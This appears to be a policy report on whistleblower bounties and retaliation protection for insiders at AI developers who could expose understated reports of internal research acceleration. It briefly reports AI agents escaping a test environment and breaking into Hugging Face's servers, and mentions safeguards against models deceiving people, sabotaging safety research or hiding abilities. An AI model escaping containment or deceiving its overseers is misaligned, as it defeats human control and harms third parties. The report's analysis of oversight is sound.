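Definitions also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a revised threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report, so an insider who compares an old memo with a new filing may be comparing claims made under different definitions. Some of these changes may not be innocent. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects developers to modify a threshold, or find some other way to ignore it, if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Emails about why a company changed its definition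 could be more useful to a prosecutor than the figures.

### What outsiders can catch

People outside a company can sometimes find a possible violation by reading its public documents closely. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without special safeguards. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had classed the model as a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's safety framework required the safeguards for such models, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities.

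OpenAI denied breaking the law. It read its framework as requiring these safeguards only if a high-risk model could also work independently for long periods, and said its tests and internal experts had found no such ability. But it conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the wording did not look ambiguous. The California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

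The Midas Project made this accusation without an insider by comparing OpenAI's framework with what the company published about the model. An insider could provide evidence for or against the parts of OpenAI's defence that outsiders can't check. Old emails might show that staff had always read the framework as OpenAI now does, or that they adopted this reading only after the model reached the high-risk level. Test results might show whether the internal experts agreed about the model's autonomy.

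Public documents are much less useful for catching an understatement, because developers don't publish most of the relevant data. Outsiders can track the pace of improvement in released models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index had grown almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. But the speedup came in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, and outsiders cannot tell from benchmark scores alone how much of it came from new training methods and how much from AI doing research.

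Released models can also give the wrong idea of the pace. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The scores of unreleased models made that argument untenable, and the newest of them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. METR (2026) had tested one new model, Claude Opus 5.5, over ten business days in September. According to Mowshowitz, the published estimate at that point was an acceleration of at least 1.5.

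### Fewer people with the whole picture

To prove a deliberate understatement, someone has to know what the internal evidence shows, what the company filed, and whether the people behind the filing knew that the two differed. Three different teams may hold these facts. A researcher might see a steep benchmark trend but never read the confidential summary sent to California. The policy employee who wrote the summary might have received a single figure from a manager and never seen the trend.

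Developers have good reason to divide knowledge this way, because the details that would prove an understatement, such as how well new training methods work, are also the ones competitors and spies most want. Even at Anthropic, where METR could ask researchers from different teams, staff had no consensus about how much of the faster progress came from AI. To form its own view, METR needed data on two stages of training, computing power, unreleased models and forecasts. Few employees are likely to have access to all of that.

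Using AI agents for research could further reduce the number of witnesses. Suppose a study of internal acceleration once took six people to collect the data, run the tests, check the results and draft the findings. If two people now direct agents that do most of this work, only those two may notice that a result was left out of the final report. The agents' logs could record the work in more detail than the six people did, but they help only if someone is allowed to read them and has a reason to look. An agent also can't receive an SEC whistleblower award, because only individuals are eligible.

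Automating AI research would leave fewer witnesses to misreporting, which would lower the odds of detecting it, and would also make it more important to report internal acceleration accurately. This automation was at an early stage in October 2026. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described early signs that it soon might. For now, people still do or supervise enough of the work to know when a published figure looks wrong, even if most of them could prove only part of the case.

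## Whether a bounty changes an insider's decision when protection alone does not

An insider who can prove an understatement still has to decide whether reporting it is worth the risk. Retaliation protection lowers that risk, and a bounty adds a reward for taking it. Staff at AI developers already have some protection, but they can earn a bounty only if the developer's false report also broke securities or tax law or involved government money.

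### What protection exists in December 2026

California's SB 53 protects "covered employees", the staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone. Under the text archived by AGORA, a developer may not punish these employees for going to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a supervisor or a colleague with authority to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has either created a specific and substantial danger through catastrophic risk or broken SB 53's rules on reporting. *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), a Bloomberg Government opinion article by two whistleblower lawyers, states that the law protects only reports of catastrophic risk. It omits the second ground, which would cover most false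 statements in a self-report.

An employee who sues under SB 53 must show that their report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. A judge can block the retaliation while the case continues and order the company to pay the employee's legal fees. The same lawyers pointed out that SB 53 does not expressly provide compensation for lost earnings or distress. Its civil penalty applies to false statements and missing reports, not to retaliation.

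An older California law fills some of these gaps. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of any law to the government or inside the company. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* calls it the most important existing protection for staff at frontier AI companies. Section 1102.5 would cover an infrastructure engineer who holds the compute records but has no responsibility for safety, though not if the engineer reported only a danger that breaks no law.

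Insiders also need immunity for handing over the evidence, since a developer's estimates of its internal acceleration are probably trade secrets. Since 2016, federal law has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An insider could therefore give California's Attorney General an unredacted estimate that contradicts a statement made under SB 53. The immunity would be much less certain if the company had understated its acceleration only in a voluntary document that no law covered.

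SB 53 also requires large developers to let covered employees report anonymously inside the company and to give them monthly updates on the investigation. OpenAI already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" in 2024, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Anonymity protects an employee best when many people have the same information. If only five people have seen an estimate, their manager may be able to guess who reported it.

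The EU's general whistleblower directive began to protect people who report breaches of the AI Act on 2 August 2026. It covers people who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors and job applicants. Once they show that they reported a breach and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that it acted for another reason. The AI Office opened an online reporting tool in November 2025, before this protection applied. The tool accepts anonymous reports and lets officials ask follow-up questions without learning who sent them. Neither the directive nor the AI Act offers an award. An engineer fired in San Francisco might also struggle to use European employment protections.

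Congress has not passed a law specifically for AI whistleblowers. Senator Grassley, who led the revival of qui tam suits in 1986, introduced the best-known proposal, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. The bill has no bounty, but according to Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, whistleblowers who won a retaliation case would get their jobs back, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses.

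In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not finished by early November. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) also describes a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, with its own whistleblower protections. It does not mention an award in any of the three proposals. Both publications come from advocates of stronger whistleblower laws.

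| Law or proposal | Who it protects | What they can report | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | None |
| California Labor Code section 1102.5, in force | Employees in California | A suspected violation of any law | None |
| EU whistleblower directive, applied to the AI Act since August 2026 | People who learn of a breach through their work | A breach of the AI Act | None |
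| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, not yet law | Employees and contractors | A federal violation connected with AI, or a substantial and specific danger that the company has not addressed | None |

The federal bill covers only violations of federal law, so it would leave out one of the most relevant cases, a false statement in a report to California, which breaks state law. An insider who exposed the statement would instead have to show a reasonable belief that it concealed a danger. Gitau and colleagues proposed adding violations of state AI laws. They also objected that requiring proof that a company failed to respond to a danger would let the company defend itself by citing almost any response, however weak.

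### Equity that a court may not restore

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to promise never to criticise the company. He risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity (shares or similar rights he had already earned). OpenAI later backed down and, LawAI reports, apologised for the terms, but Kokotajlo did not know it would when he refused.

That June, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a "right to warn" the public about AI. Most whistleblower laws could not help them, because the risks they feared were not illegal. An insider who wanted to reveal that a company's research was going much faster than people thought would face the same problem if the company had made no false statement about it.

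Equity makes retaliation unusually costly for employees of AI companies. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data showing median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic's engineers, 44% to 57% of it in equity. Because a private company usually decides when its staff can sell shares, an employee who falls out with management may have several years' pay in shares they cannot sell.

Courts have not settled whether they would fully compensate such an employee. Suppose an engineer earning $557,000 a year, half of it in equity, is fired, spends two years out of work and loses $2 million of vested equity. The total loss is about $3.1 million. If "double back pay" means only twice the lost salary, the engineer recovers about $1.1 million, or 36% of the loss. If it also includes the equity the engineer would have earned in those two years, the recovery is about $2.2 million, or 72%. Other damages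 might cover the vested equity, but courts have sometimes treated equity as too speculative to value, and in *Shah v. Skillz* a California court held that stock options are not wages. The engineer's expected recovery is any of these figures multiplied by the chance of winning.

Insiders can lose more than pay. Many researchers at AI companies are in the United States on visas that depend on their employer, so being fired can force them to leave the country. Confidentiality agreements can also deter people who would win in court. The US Government Accountability Office reported in March 2026 that broad agreements discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know they are unenforceable. The federal bills would stop a company from enforcing such an agreement against a whistleblower but, unlike the SEC's rule, would not punish the company for writing one.

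Outside evaluators have even less protection. SB 53 covers only employees, and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act covers employees and contractors. A METR researcher who tests a developer's models works for METR, often without payment from the developer, and so would probably not be covered by either.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate. On 1 October, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact; Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation; and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager.

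OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It has not published details of what the three did.

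The researchers describe the events differently. Korbak said that OpenAI's reason, given only verbally, was how Korbak had communicated with METR. According to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), Balesni reported being told that OpenAI had lost trust because Balesni was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". OpenAI told Wang that the problem was access to an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied in a joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the company had granted this access for recruiting and that its IT staff had failed to remove it when Wang asked. They say Wang then opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

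In the letter, they also denied that any of them had leaked to *The Information*, which had published an article on how hard OpenAI's newest models were to monitor. They argued that the company was writing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation while the investigation was under way, and that Korbak had tried to follow them. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right because the deciding evidence is inside OpenAI.

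Even if the researchers are right, SB 53 might not have protected them. It lists the people to whom a covered employee may report, and an outside evaluator is not among them. Neither side's public account describes a report to a regulator or an accusation that OpenAI had broken the law. A bounty would not have helped either, because nobody had submitted a tip that could lead to a sanction.

The dismissals may still affect whether other insiders report. Korbak and colleagues wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak and no longer knew where they stood. If OpenAI's account is right, employees who follow its policies have less to fear, but they can't judge this without knowing what the three did wrong. Insiders decide based on the risk they perceive, and an unexplained dismissal can make reporting seem riskier whether or not it was retaliation.

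Other cases are also disputed. OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of the executive objecting to a product launch. The company said the executive had discriminated against a male employee, which the executive denies. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reports that a former xAI engineer sued in California, alleging that he was fired after repeatedly raising concerns about the company's chatbot. Such cases give insiders reason to worry, but we can't use them to estimate how likely retaliation is, because people who raise concerns and keep their jobs seldom make the news.

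### A rule for deciding whether to report

A simple model shows how a bounty and protection combine. An insider who weighs expected gains against expected losses reports if

*qbF* + *M* > *r*(1 − *g*)*L* + *C*

Here *F* is the sanction, *b* is the share of it paid to the whistleblower, and *q* is the chance that a sound tip ends in payment. *M* is the moral value of reporting, which we can think of as the most the insider would give up to do the right thing. *L* is what the insider loses if the company retaliates, *r* is the chance that it does, and *g* is the share of that loss the insider expects to recover. *C* covers burdens that arise even without retaliation, such as legal fees, stress and lost friendships.

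Nobody has measured these quantities for AI developers, so the values here are illustrative. This example sets *q* = 0.1, *b* = 0.2, *r* = 0.5, *M* = *C* = 0 and *L* = $2 million, which is close to what Kokotajlo put at risk. The insider expects to receive 2% of the sanction. Without protection, the expected loss is $1 million, so reporting pays only if the sanction exceeds $50 million. If the insider expects to recover 60% of the loss, for example through a 75% chance of winning back 80% of it, the expected loss falls to $400,000 and the break-even sanction to $20 million.

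The table changes one input at a time:

| Change | Break-even sanction with no recovery | Break-even sanction with 60% recovery |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50 million | $20 million |
| Chance of payment is 1 in 4 | $20 million | $8 million |
| Chance of payment is 1 in 40 | $200 million | $80 million |
| Whistleblower's share is 30% | $33 million | $13 million |
| Chance of retaliation is 25% | $25 million | $10 million |
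| Loss from retaliation is $5 million | $125 million | $50 million |
| Other costs are $200,000 | $60 million | $30 million |
| Moral value is $300,000 | $35 million | $5 million |
| Moral value is $400,000 | $30 million | Just under the point where no bounty is needed |
| Moral value above $1 million | No bounty needed | No bounty needed |

The chance of payment matters most here and is the hardest to estimate. The SEC's published totals are consistent with a chance anywhere from one in four to one in forty for a well-documented tip. Moral value also has a large effect. Each extra dollar of it lowers the break-even sanction by $50, because the insider expects only two cents from each dollar of sanction. A moral value of zero is probably too low for most people who would consider reporting, because relators who had won large awards told interviewers that money was not their motive.

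### What the penalty caps allow

The penalty caps in the main AI laws show how much a bounty could be worth. The table applies a 20% share and a one in ten chance of payment to the highest sanction under each law:

| Law | Maximum sanction | Expected bounty |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $20,000 |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $20,000, then $60,000 |
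| EU AI Act, for makers of general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $12 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion |

Under SB 53, a developer would need 50 violations, each drawing the maximum penalty, to reach the break-even sanction if the insider recovers none of the loss from reporting, and 20 if the insider recovers 60% of it. A developer that made one false statement in every quarterly summary would take twelve and a half years to reach 50 violations and five years to reach 20. Even if payment were certain and the insider received a 30% share, the award from a single maximum penalty would not cover the $400,000 expected loss that remains after good protection.

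California can sometimes seek money under other laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Unfair competition penalties are at most $2,500 per violation, but courts can count many violations when a company deceives the public. Johnson & Johnson, for example, had to pay $302 million over misleading marketing of pelvic mesh. A court would have far fewer violations to count if only a state office received a false summary.

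On these figures, better protection would change many more insiders' decisions than a small bounty would. Suppose California paid 20% of SB 53's $1 million penalty, and insiders expected to recover 60% of their losses. The bounty would persuade only those who put the moral value of reporting between $380,000 and $400,000, since anyone above that range would report without it and anyone below would stay silent despite it. Raising the expected recovery from nothing to 60% would persuade everyone who put that value between $400,000 and $1 million.

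A bounty this small would even reduce reporting if being paid made insiders feel more than $20,000 worse about coming forward. The EU's cap on fines is high enough to allow a bounty that could outweigh both this reluctance and the fear of retaliation. A fine of $60 million, a tenth of the maximum for a company with a $20 billion turnover, would give an insider an expected $1.2 million, more than the $1 million expected loss from retaliation without any protection. EU law would first have to let the Commission pay whistleblowers, and the Commission would have to be willing to impose such a fine.

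### Late payments and cautious insiders

The decision rule does not account for delay, although retaliation usually comes well before the bounty. If payment takes five years, about as long as Kim Gwang-ho waited for his award in the Hyundai case, a 5% discount rate raises the break-even sanction from $50 million to about $64 million. If payment takes as long as the average mandatory IRS award, the break-even sanction rises to about $85 million.

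The break-even calculation also assumes that the insider doesn't mind risk. At the $50 million break-even point, reporting offers a one in ten chance of winning $10 million and a one in two chance of losing $2 million. The expected gain equals the expected loss, but most people with a family and a mortgage would probably refuse.

A standard model of this caution assumes that each doubling of wealth is worth the same to a person, so going from $1 million to $2 million matters as much as going from $2 million to $4 million. Suppose the insider has $3 million, including the $2 million at risk, and payment and retaliation are independent. If the insider recovered none of the loss, the sanction would have to be about $2.1 billion for reporting to be worthwhile. If protection reliably restored 60% of any loss, a sanction of about $48 million would be enough.

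Protection can therefore make a bounty far more effective for a cautious insider, because a large payment is worth much less to someone who will probably lose most of their savings before they have any chance of receiving it. However, the calculation treats the recovery as certain. If the insider has to win a lawsuit to get it, they might lose, so the break-even sanction would be higher than $48 million.

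Punishing companies for retaliation would also help, by making it less likely. Gitau and colleagues proposed fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue per violation, or up to $200 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue. In the basic example without recovery, halving the chance of retaliation halves the break-even sanction to $25 million. A lower chance of retaliation also helps employees whose main fear is losing a visa, which money paid years later cannot restore.

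### From one insider to the detection odds

A false self-report comes to light if any one of the people with proof reports it and someone in authority believes them, or if the authorities discover it without an insider. The detection odds are therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)^*n*

where *p* is the chance of discovery without insiders, *n* is the number of insiders with proof, and *a* is the chance that any one of them reports and is believed. The formula works by multiplying the chances that everyone fails. If 20 people have proof and each has a 3% chance of exposing the falsehood, the chance that none does is 0.97^20, or about 54%. Multiplying by the 95% chance that the authorities also miss it gives about 52%, so the detection odds are about 48%.

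The next table keeps *p* at 5%. These inputs are illustrative too.

| Insiders with proof | *a* = 1% | *a* = 3% | *a* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 10% | 18% | 44% |
| 20 | 22% | 48% | 88% |

Small changes in individual decisions can matter a lot when many people have proof. With 20 insiders, raising *a* from 1% to 3% lifts the detection odds from about 22% to 48%. With five, the same change lifts them only from about 10% to 18%. A developer that shares its estimates with only a few people weakens any scheme that relies on insiders. Anonymity also protects those few people less, so each has more reason to fear retaliation.

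*a* depends on both whether an insider reports and whether the authorities believe the report, and a bounty can raise only the chance of reporting. Suppose one insider in ten reports and the authorities believe 30% of those who do, so *a* is 3%. Doubling either the number who report or the share who are believed would raise *a* to 6%. If a state office has no one who can judge a dispute about research speed, hiring two people who can might raise *a* as much as a generous bounty would, and might cost less.

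The formula assumes that insiders decide independently, which is unlikely because they have the same employer, hear about the same dismissals and would report to the same officials. If their chances rise and fall together, the detection odds are lower than the formula gives. Suppose the authority handling tips has a 50% chance of being competent, in which case each insider has a 6% chance of exposing the falsehood, and otherwise ignores everyone. The average chance per insider is still 3%, but with 20 insiders the detection odds fall from 48% to 39%. At the extreme, if all 20 always made the same choice and got the same response, they would add no more than one insider would, and the odds would be about 8%.

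People can also influence each other directly. Someone who knows that 19 colleagues have seen the same figures may wait for one of them to act, which lowers *a* as *n* grows. But a second person may speak up once the first has, and an investigator who doubted one account may believe two that agree.

The formula also counts only insiders who can prove the whole case, and a large developer may have very few of them. Suppose ten researchers know the true acceleration, ten policy employees know what the company filed, and the authorities need someone from each group. If each person independently has a 3% chance of coming forward with credible evidence, the chance of detection is about 7%, compared with 46% if each of the 20 could prove the whole case alone. An agency that could use the first tip to demand the other half of the evidence from the company would recover much of that difference.

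## How a bounty for false AI reports could be designed

Congress or a state legislature could create a bounty specifically for false AI self-reports, so insiders would no longer have to show that a report also cheated investors, the tax authorities or a government customer. Lawmakers could build on two detailed proposals: a research paper's plan for an AI whistleblower office, and a bill that the Senate has passed, which would pay for tips about smuggled AI chips.

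### An AI whistleblower office

Beri and Baker used their 30 case studies to make ten recommendations for an office that would take tips about the whole AI industry. They want the office to pay whistleblowers a large percentage of the sanction, and sanctions to exceed what a company expects to gain by breaking the law. They would start from the SEC's award range of 10% to 30% and go higher unless sanctions are very large, because AI staff who report may give up lucrative careers in a small, close-knit industry.

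They also recommend a ban on retaliation, preferably one that officials enforce proactively, and witness protection for people who face threats of violence. At least four of the 30 whistleblowers received death threats. Tipsters could stay anonymous by using a lawyer or an online platform, and the office would need good cybersecurity to protect their names. The other recommendations are enough staff and money to process tips, publicity and training, public endorsements to build trust, and an advice service for people who aren't sure they have seen a violation. Trust may matter a lot, since in at least 40% of the cases the whistleblower doubted that anyone would act on the report.

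The plan assumes a rule and a large sanction for breaking it, but neither exists yet for internal acceleration. Beri and Baker chose to study how to attract tips, not how to process them, so they don't explain how officials would decide whether a disputed estimate was false.

### The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act

Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced the chip whistleblower bill in April 2025, and the Senate passed it on 20 May 2026. It then went to the House, where a similar bill had been pending since December 2025, and does not appear to have become law. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that lawmakers moved in July to add three export-control measures to the annual defence bill, but the whistleblower bill does not seem to have been one of them.

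The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* would create an award programme at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. BIS would have 60 days to decide whether a tip was credible and, if so, would have to open an investigation. It could then pay the whistleblower 10% to 30% of the fine it collected. Foreigners could claim awards. Compliance staff and internal auditors would usually have to report internally and wait 120 days, much as they do at the SEC. The bill would not exclude people merely because they took part in the violation.

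Awards would come from a fund of fines from whistleblower cases, and BIS would cover the start-up costs from its existing budget. *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, puts the median of BIS's annual penalties since 2011 at $29 million and predicts that the programme will pay for itself. It also warns that BIS might pursue unjust penalties if it could spend the fund on general enforcement. The Senate text allows such spending once BIS has paid all outstanding awards.

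Under the Senate version of the *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, BIS "may" pay an award, so a whistleblower whose tip led to a large fine could still get nothing. The House version requires payment, but only if the fine is greater than $1 million. If California copied that threshold into SB 53, nobody could earn a bounty for exposing a single false statement, because the maximum penalty per violation is $1 million. The SEC's threshold would have the same effect.

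A percentage award suits chip smuggling much better than false reporting. BIS can fine a violator up to twice the value of the transaction, so a smuggled shipment worth $100 million could bring a $200 million fine and an award of $20 million to $60 million. A false safety report has no transaction value from which to calculate a fine.

### What would count as a violation

A bounty for understatements would first need a law that requires developers to report their internal acceleration. If the law required only a single figure, a company could report its lowest estimate. The law could instead require every estimate that research leaders had used to make decisions since the last report. The developer in the earlier example, which had estimates of 1.6, 1.9 and 2.6, would then have to report all three, but could explain why it distrusted the highest.

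The company would break the law only if the people who signed the report knew it left out an estimate, or had avoided finding out. The legislature could also drop the materiality requirement for this figure, so that investigators would not have to argue about whether any official would have acted on the truth.

A narrow definition would also help officials avoid mistakes, because they are more likely to be right about whether a report left out a documented estimate than about which method of estimating acceleration is best. *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* (Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo, 2017) presents a model in which such mistakes matter a great deal. In the model, companies break the law if courts demand too much proof, because whistleblowers expect to lose and stay silent. Companies also break the law if courts demand too little, because whistleblowers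 then accuse honest companies as well as dishonest ones, and a company gains nothing by being honest. Large rewards can still work, but only with tough penalties for knowingly false reports.

### Who could claim

Employees and contractors would be the main claimants. Staff who check compliance with a safety framework could claim 30 days after reporting internally, which would give the company time to correct an honest mistake. A 120-day wait would be too long if developers report every quarter, because the company could file another false report before it ended.

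It would probably be better to protect outside evaluators from retaliation and let them report violations to the state, but not to pay them a bounty. If METR's staff could earn millions by reporting what they saw at one developer, other developers would have good reason to deny them access. Evaluators also need a bounty less, since finding problems is already their job.

People who took part in the false report should usually be able to claim a bounty. Between 20% and 33% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample were complicit in what they exposed. An analyst who lowered a figure on a manager's orders may be the only person who can prove that the manager knew the true figure. The law could reduce the analyst's award and deny the manager one, much as the IRS programme denies awards to people convicted over tax evasion they planned.

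The law should not make insiders report internally before they can claim an award. Buccirossi and colleagues found that guilty managers can use an internal channel to learn who knows about the violation and buy that person's silence. But a large bounty may discourage people from preventing a false report. A researcher who spots a false figure in a draft could warn the company and earn nothing, or wait until the company files the report and then claim an award. In a model by Iwasaki (2025), internal reporting first rises as the external reward grows, then falls to zero. A legislature could limit this by reducing the award for anyone who saw the false draft and said nothing.

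### Who would investigate, and what if nobody did

A bounty law could give California's Office of Emergency Services and Attorney General a joint team that includes a few people who understand AI research. It could also borrow the 60-day deadline for a first decision from the U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025), though that deadline doesn't guarantee a quick result. As first introduced, the bill would have given the Bureau of Industry and Security 180 days to finish most investigations, but the version that passed only requires it to finish them in a "reasonable amount of time".

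An insider could also sue if the state did nothing. Grunewald (2025), in *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls*, suggested that qui tam suits could exist alongside an award programme for export violations. California's Private Attorneys General Act already does something similar for labour law. An employee who reports a violation to the state can sue for the penalties if officials don't take up the case within about two months, and affected employees keep 35%. The argument that relators take over the President's powers would not apply to a state law like this.

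Private suits have a serious drawback because a relator can demand documents that may describe the company's most valuable research. Two months is also too short for the state to complete a technical investigation. A better rule might let the insider ask a judge for permission to sue after a year of official inaction, with the request and evidence kept under seal. The judge could refuse if the state had investigated and found nothing wrong.

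### How large the award should be

Givati (2015), in *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards*, modelled an employer who decides whether to break the law and an employee who decides whether to report it. The employee loses something by reporting, but may also make a false report to get the reward. According to Givati (2017), in *Of Snitches and Riches*, the smallest reward that deters the employer should be higher if the employer gains a lot relative to the sanction, if the employee has a lot to lose, or if a true report is likely to fail. The rules that the SEC and the IRS used to set awards included none of these factors.

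Givati's point about the violator's gain implies that a minor violation may need a larger reward than a serious one. If a company gains *G* by breaking the law and pays *F* if caught, the law deters it only when the chance of detection is above *G*/*F*. If an understatement lets a developer release a model early and earn an extra $10 million, a $50 million penalty deters it once the chance of detection exceeds 20%. With a $15 million penalty, the chance must exceed 67%, which requires a larger reward to bring more insiders forward.

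A $1 million penalty cannot deter this developer even if exposure is certain, because the company would still be $9 million better off. A bounty could deter the understatement only if exposure had other consequences for the company, such as the loss of customers or of permission to release the model. Even if it did not, the state could use the bounty to learn how fast the research was going, which may be worth paying for in itself.

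In Givati's model, the best reward is zero if reporting harms the whistleblower too much or false reports are too likely to succeed, because a reward would then do more harm than the violation it prevents. Insiders at AI companies have a great deal to lose by reporting, but an understated figure could do much more harm than one lost career if officials rely on it to decide whether a developer needs closer supervision. The risk of false reports is a stronger argument against rewards than the harm to insiders, and it is another reason to pay only for documented omissions.

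A legislature could pay a percentage of the sanction, guarantee a minimum award, or pay a fixed sum from a public fund. The table applies these options to SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million and shows how likely payment must be for the award to cover an insider's expected loss from retaliation. In the earlier example, that loss was $1 million without protection and $400,000 with good protection.

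| Award | Payment to the insider | Chance needed to cover a $1 million loss | Chance needed to cover a $400,000 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of the sanction | $300,000 | Not enough even if certain | Not enough even if certain |
| The whole sanction | $1 million | 100% | 40% |
| 30%, with a guaranteed minimum of $3 million | $3 million | 33% | 13% |
| Fixed $10 million from a public fund | $10 million | 10% | 4% |

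If the chance of payment is one in ten, an insider with an expected loss of $1 million needs an award of $10 million. If the award is 30% of the sanction, the sanction would have to exceed $33 million. Raising the penalty to that level would be the simplest solution, because it would deter companies as well as reward insiders. For example, a penalty of 0.5% of annual revenue would be $100 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue.

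If the penalty stays at $1 million, most of the award must come from another source. *A Fresh Look at Whistleblower Rewards* (Nyreröd and Spagnolo, 2021) reviewed several programmes with small or optional payments and found little sign that they worked. For decades, a US money-laundering law allowed rewards of up to $150,000, but Nyreröd and Spagnolo knew of nobody who had received that amount. South Korea raised its maximum reward for exposing price-fixing cartels from $19,000 in 2002 to $2.8 million in 2012, partly because the smaller sums had brought too few reports. Small rewards may attract people with weak information and little to lose but fail to draw out those with the best evidence.

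A public fund could also pay whistleblowers sooner and more reliably. *Financial Rewards for Whistleblowers in the Fight Against Economic Crime* (2025) describes a model in which a regulator can reward a whistleblower even without a successful prosecution. An AI office could pay once it had confirmed that a developer's report was false, so the award would not depend on the Attorney General winning in court and collecting the penalty.

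A bounty fund needs a reliable source of money. In the defence bill for 2021, Congress created an award programme for reporting money laundering, but it set no minimum award and made payments depend on annual budgets. It added a 10% minimum and a dedicated fund in 2022. For AI, a levy of $1 million a year on each of ten large developers would pay for three $3 million awards a year and leave $1 million for staff.

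### Collusion when the award exceeds the penalty

An award of $10 million for exposing a violation that carries a $1 million penalty would give the company a reason to commit fraud. It could deliberately file a false report, have an employee expose it, pay the penalty and split the remaining $9 million with the employee. Beri and Baker therefore argue that the award should always be smaller than the sanction. If the penalty is capped at $1 million, this rule would exclude every award large enough to persuade the insider in the example.

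Excluding people who took part in the violation would not solve this problem, because the company could pick an employee uninvolved in the report, tell them where to find the evidence and secretly agree to share the award. The exclusion would catch that employee only if investigators discovered the agreement, and it would also shut out honest witnesses who took part. Banning the agreement itself would be better. Claimants could have to swear that nobody else involved in the violation would receive any of the money, and anyone who lied would have to repay the award and could face prosecution.

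Collusion would also be a poor deal for a large developer. The developer would profit only if the award exceeded the penalty plus the other costs of exposure, including legal fees, delayed releases and lost customers. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $9 million about every 70 minutes, so it would be risking a great deal for very little. The limit that Beri and Baker propose makes more sense for small companies, which SB 53's main duties don't cover.

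Dishonest employees are a bigger worry, because their employer would pay the penalty. One could lower the figure in a report, another could expose it, and the two could secretly split the award. Keeping the award below the sanction would not prevent this, because they would profit even if the award were only 10% of the sanction. Grunewald considered such a scheme extremely unlikely and knew of no examples in other successful programmes. The scheme would be even harder to carry out if the state had to prove that the senior people who signed the report knew about the missing estimate, because two junior employees could not create such a violation on their own.

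### Keeping model secrets out of tips

Evidence of internal acceleration can reveal trade secrets, so an office that collected it from every large developer would be an obvious target for foreign spies. The chip bill's confidentiality clause would not help much, because it is meant to hide the whistleblower's identity and lets officials share even that with foreign law enforcement.

The best way to protect a developer's secrets is to keep them out of the tip. To prove that a developer used a speedup estimate of 2.4 internally and left it out of its report, an insider needs the figure, its date and evidence that the signers knew about it. The insider need not reveal how AI produced the speedup. The insider could submit one page of a planning memo and a list of related documents, and the office could order the developer to produce the rest. Officials could read the most sensitive documents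 on the company's premises without taking copies.

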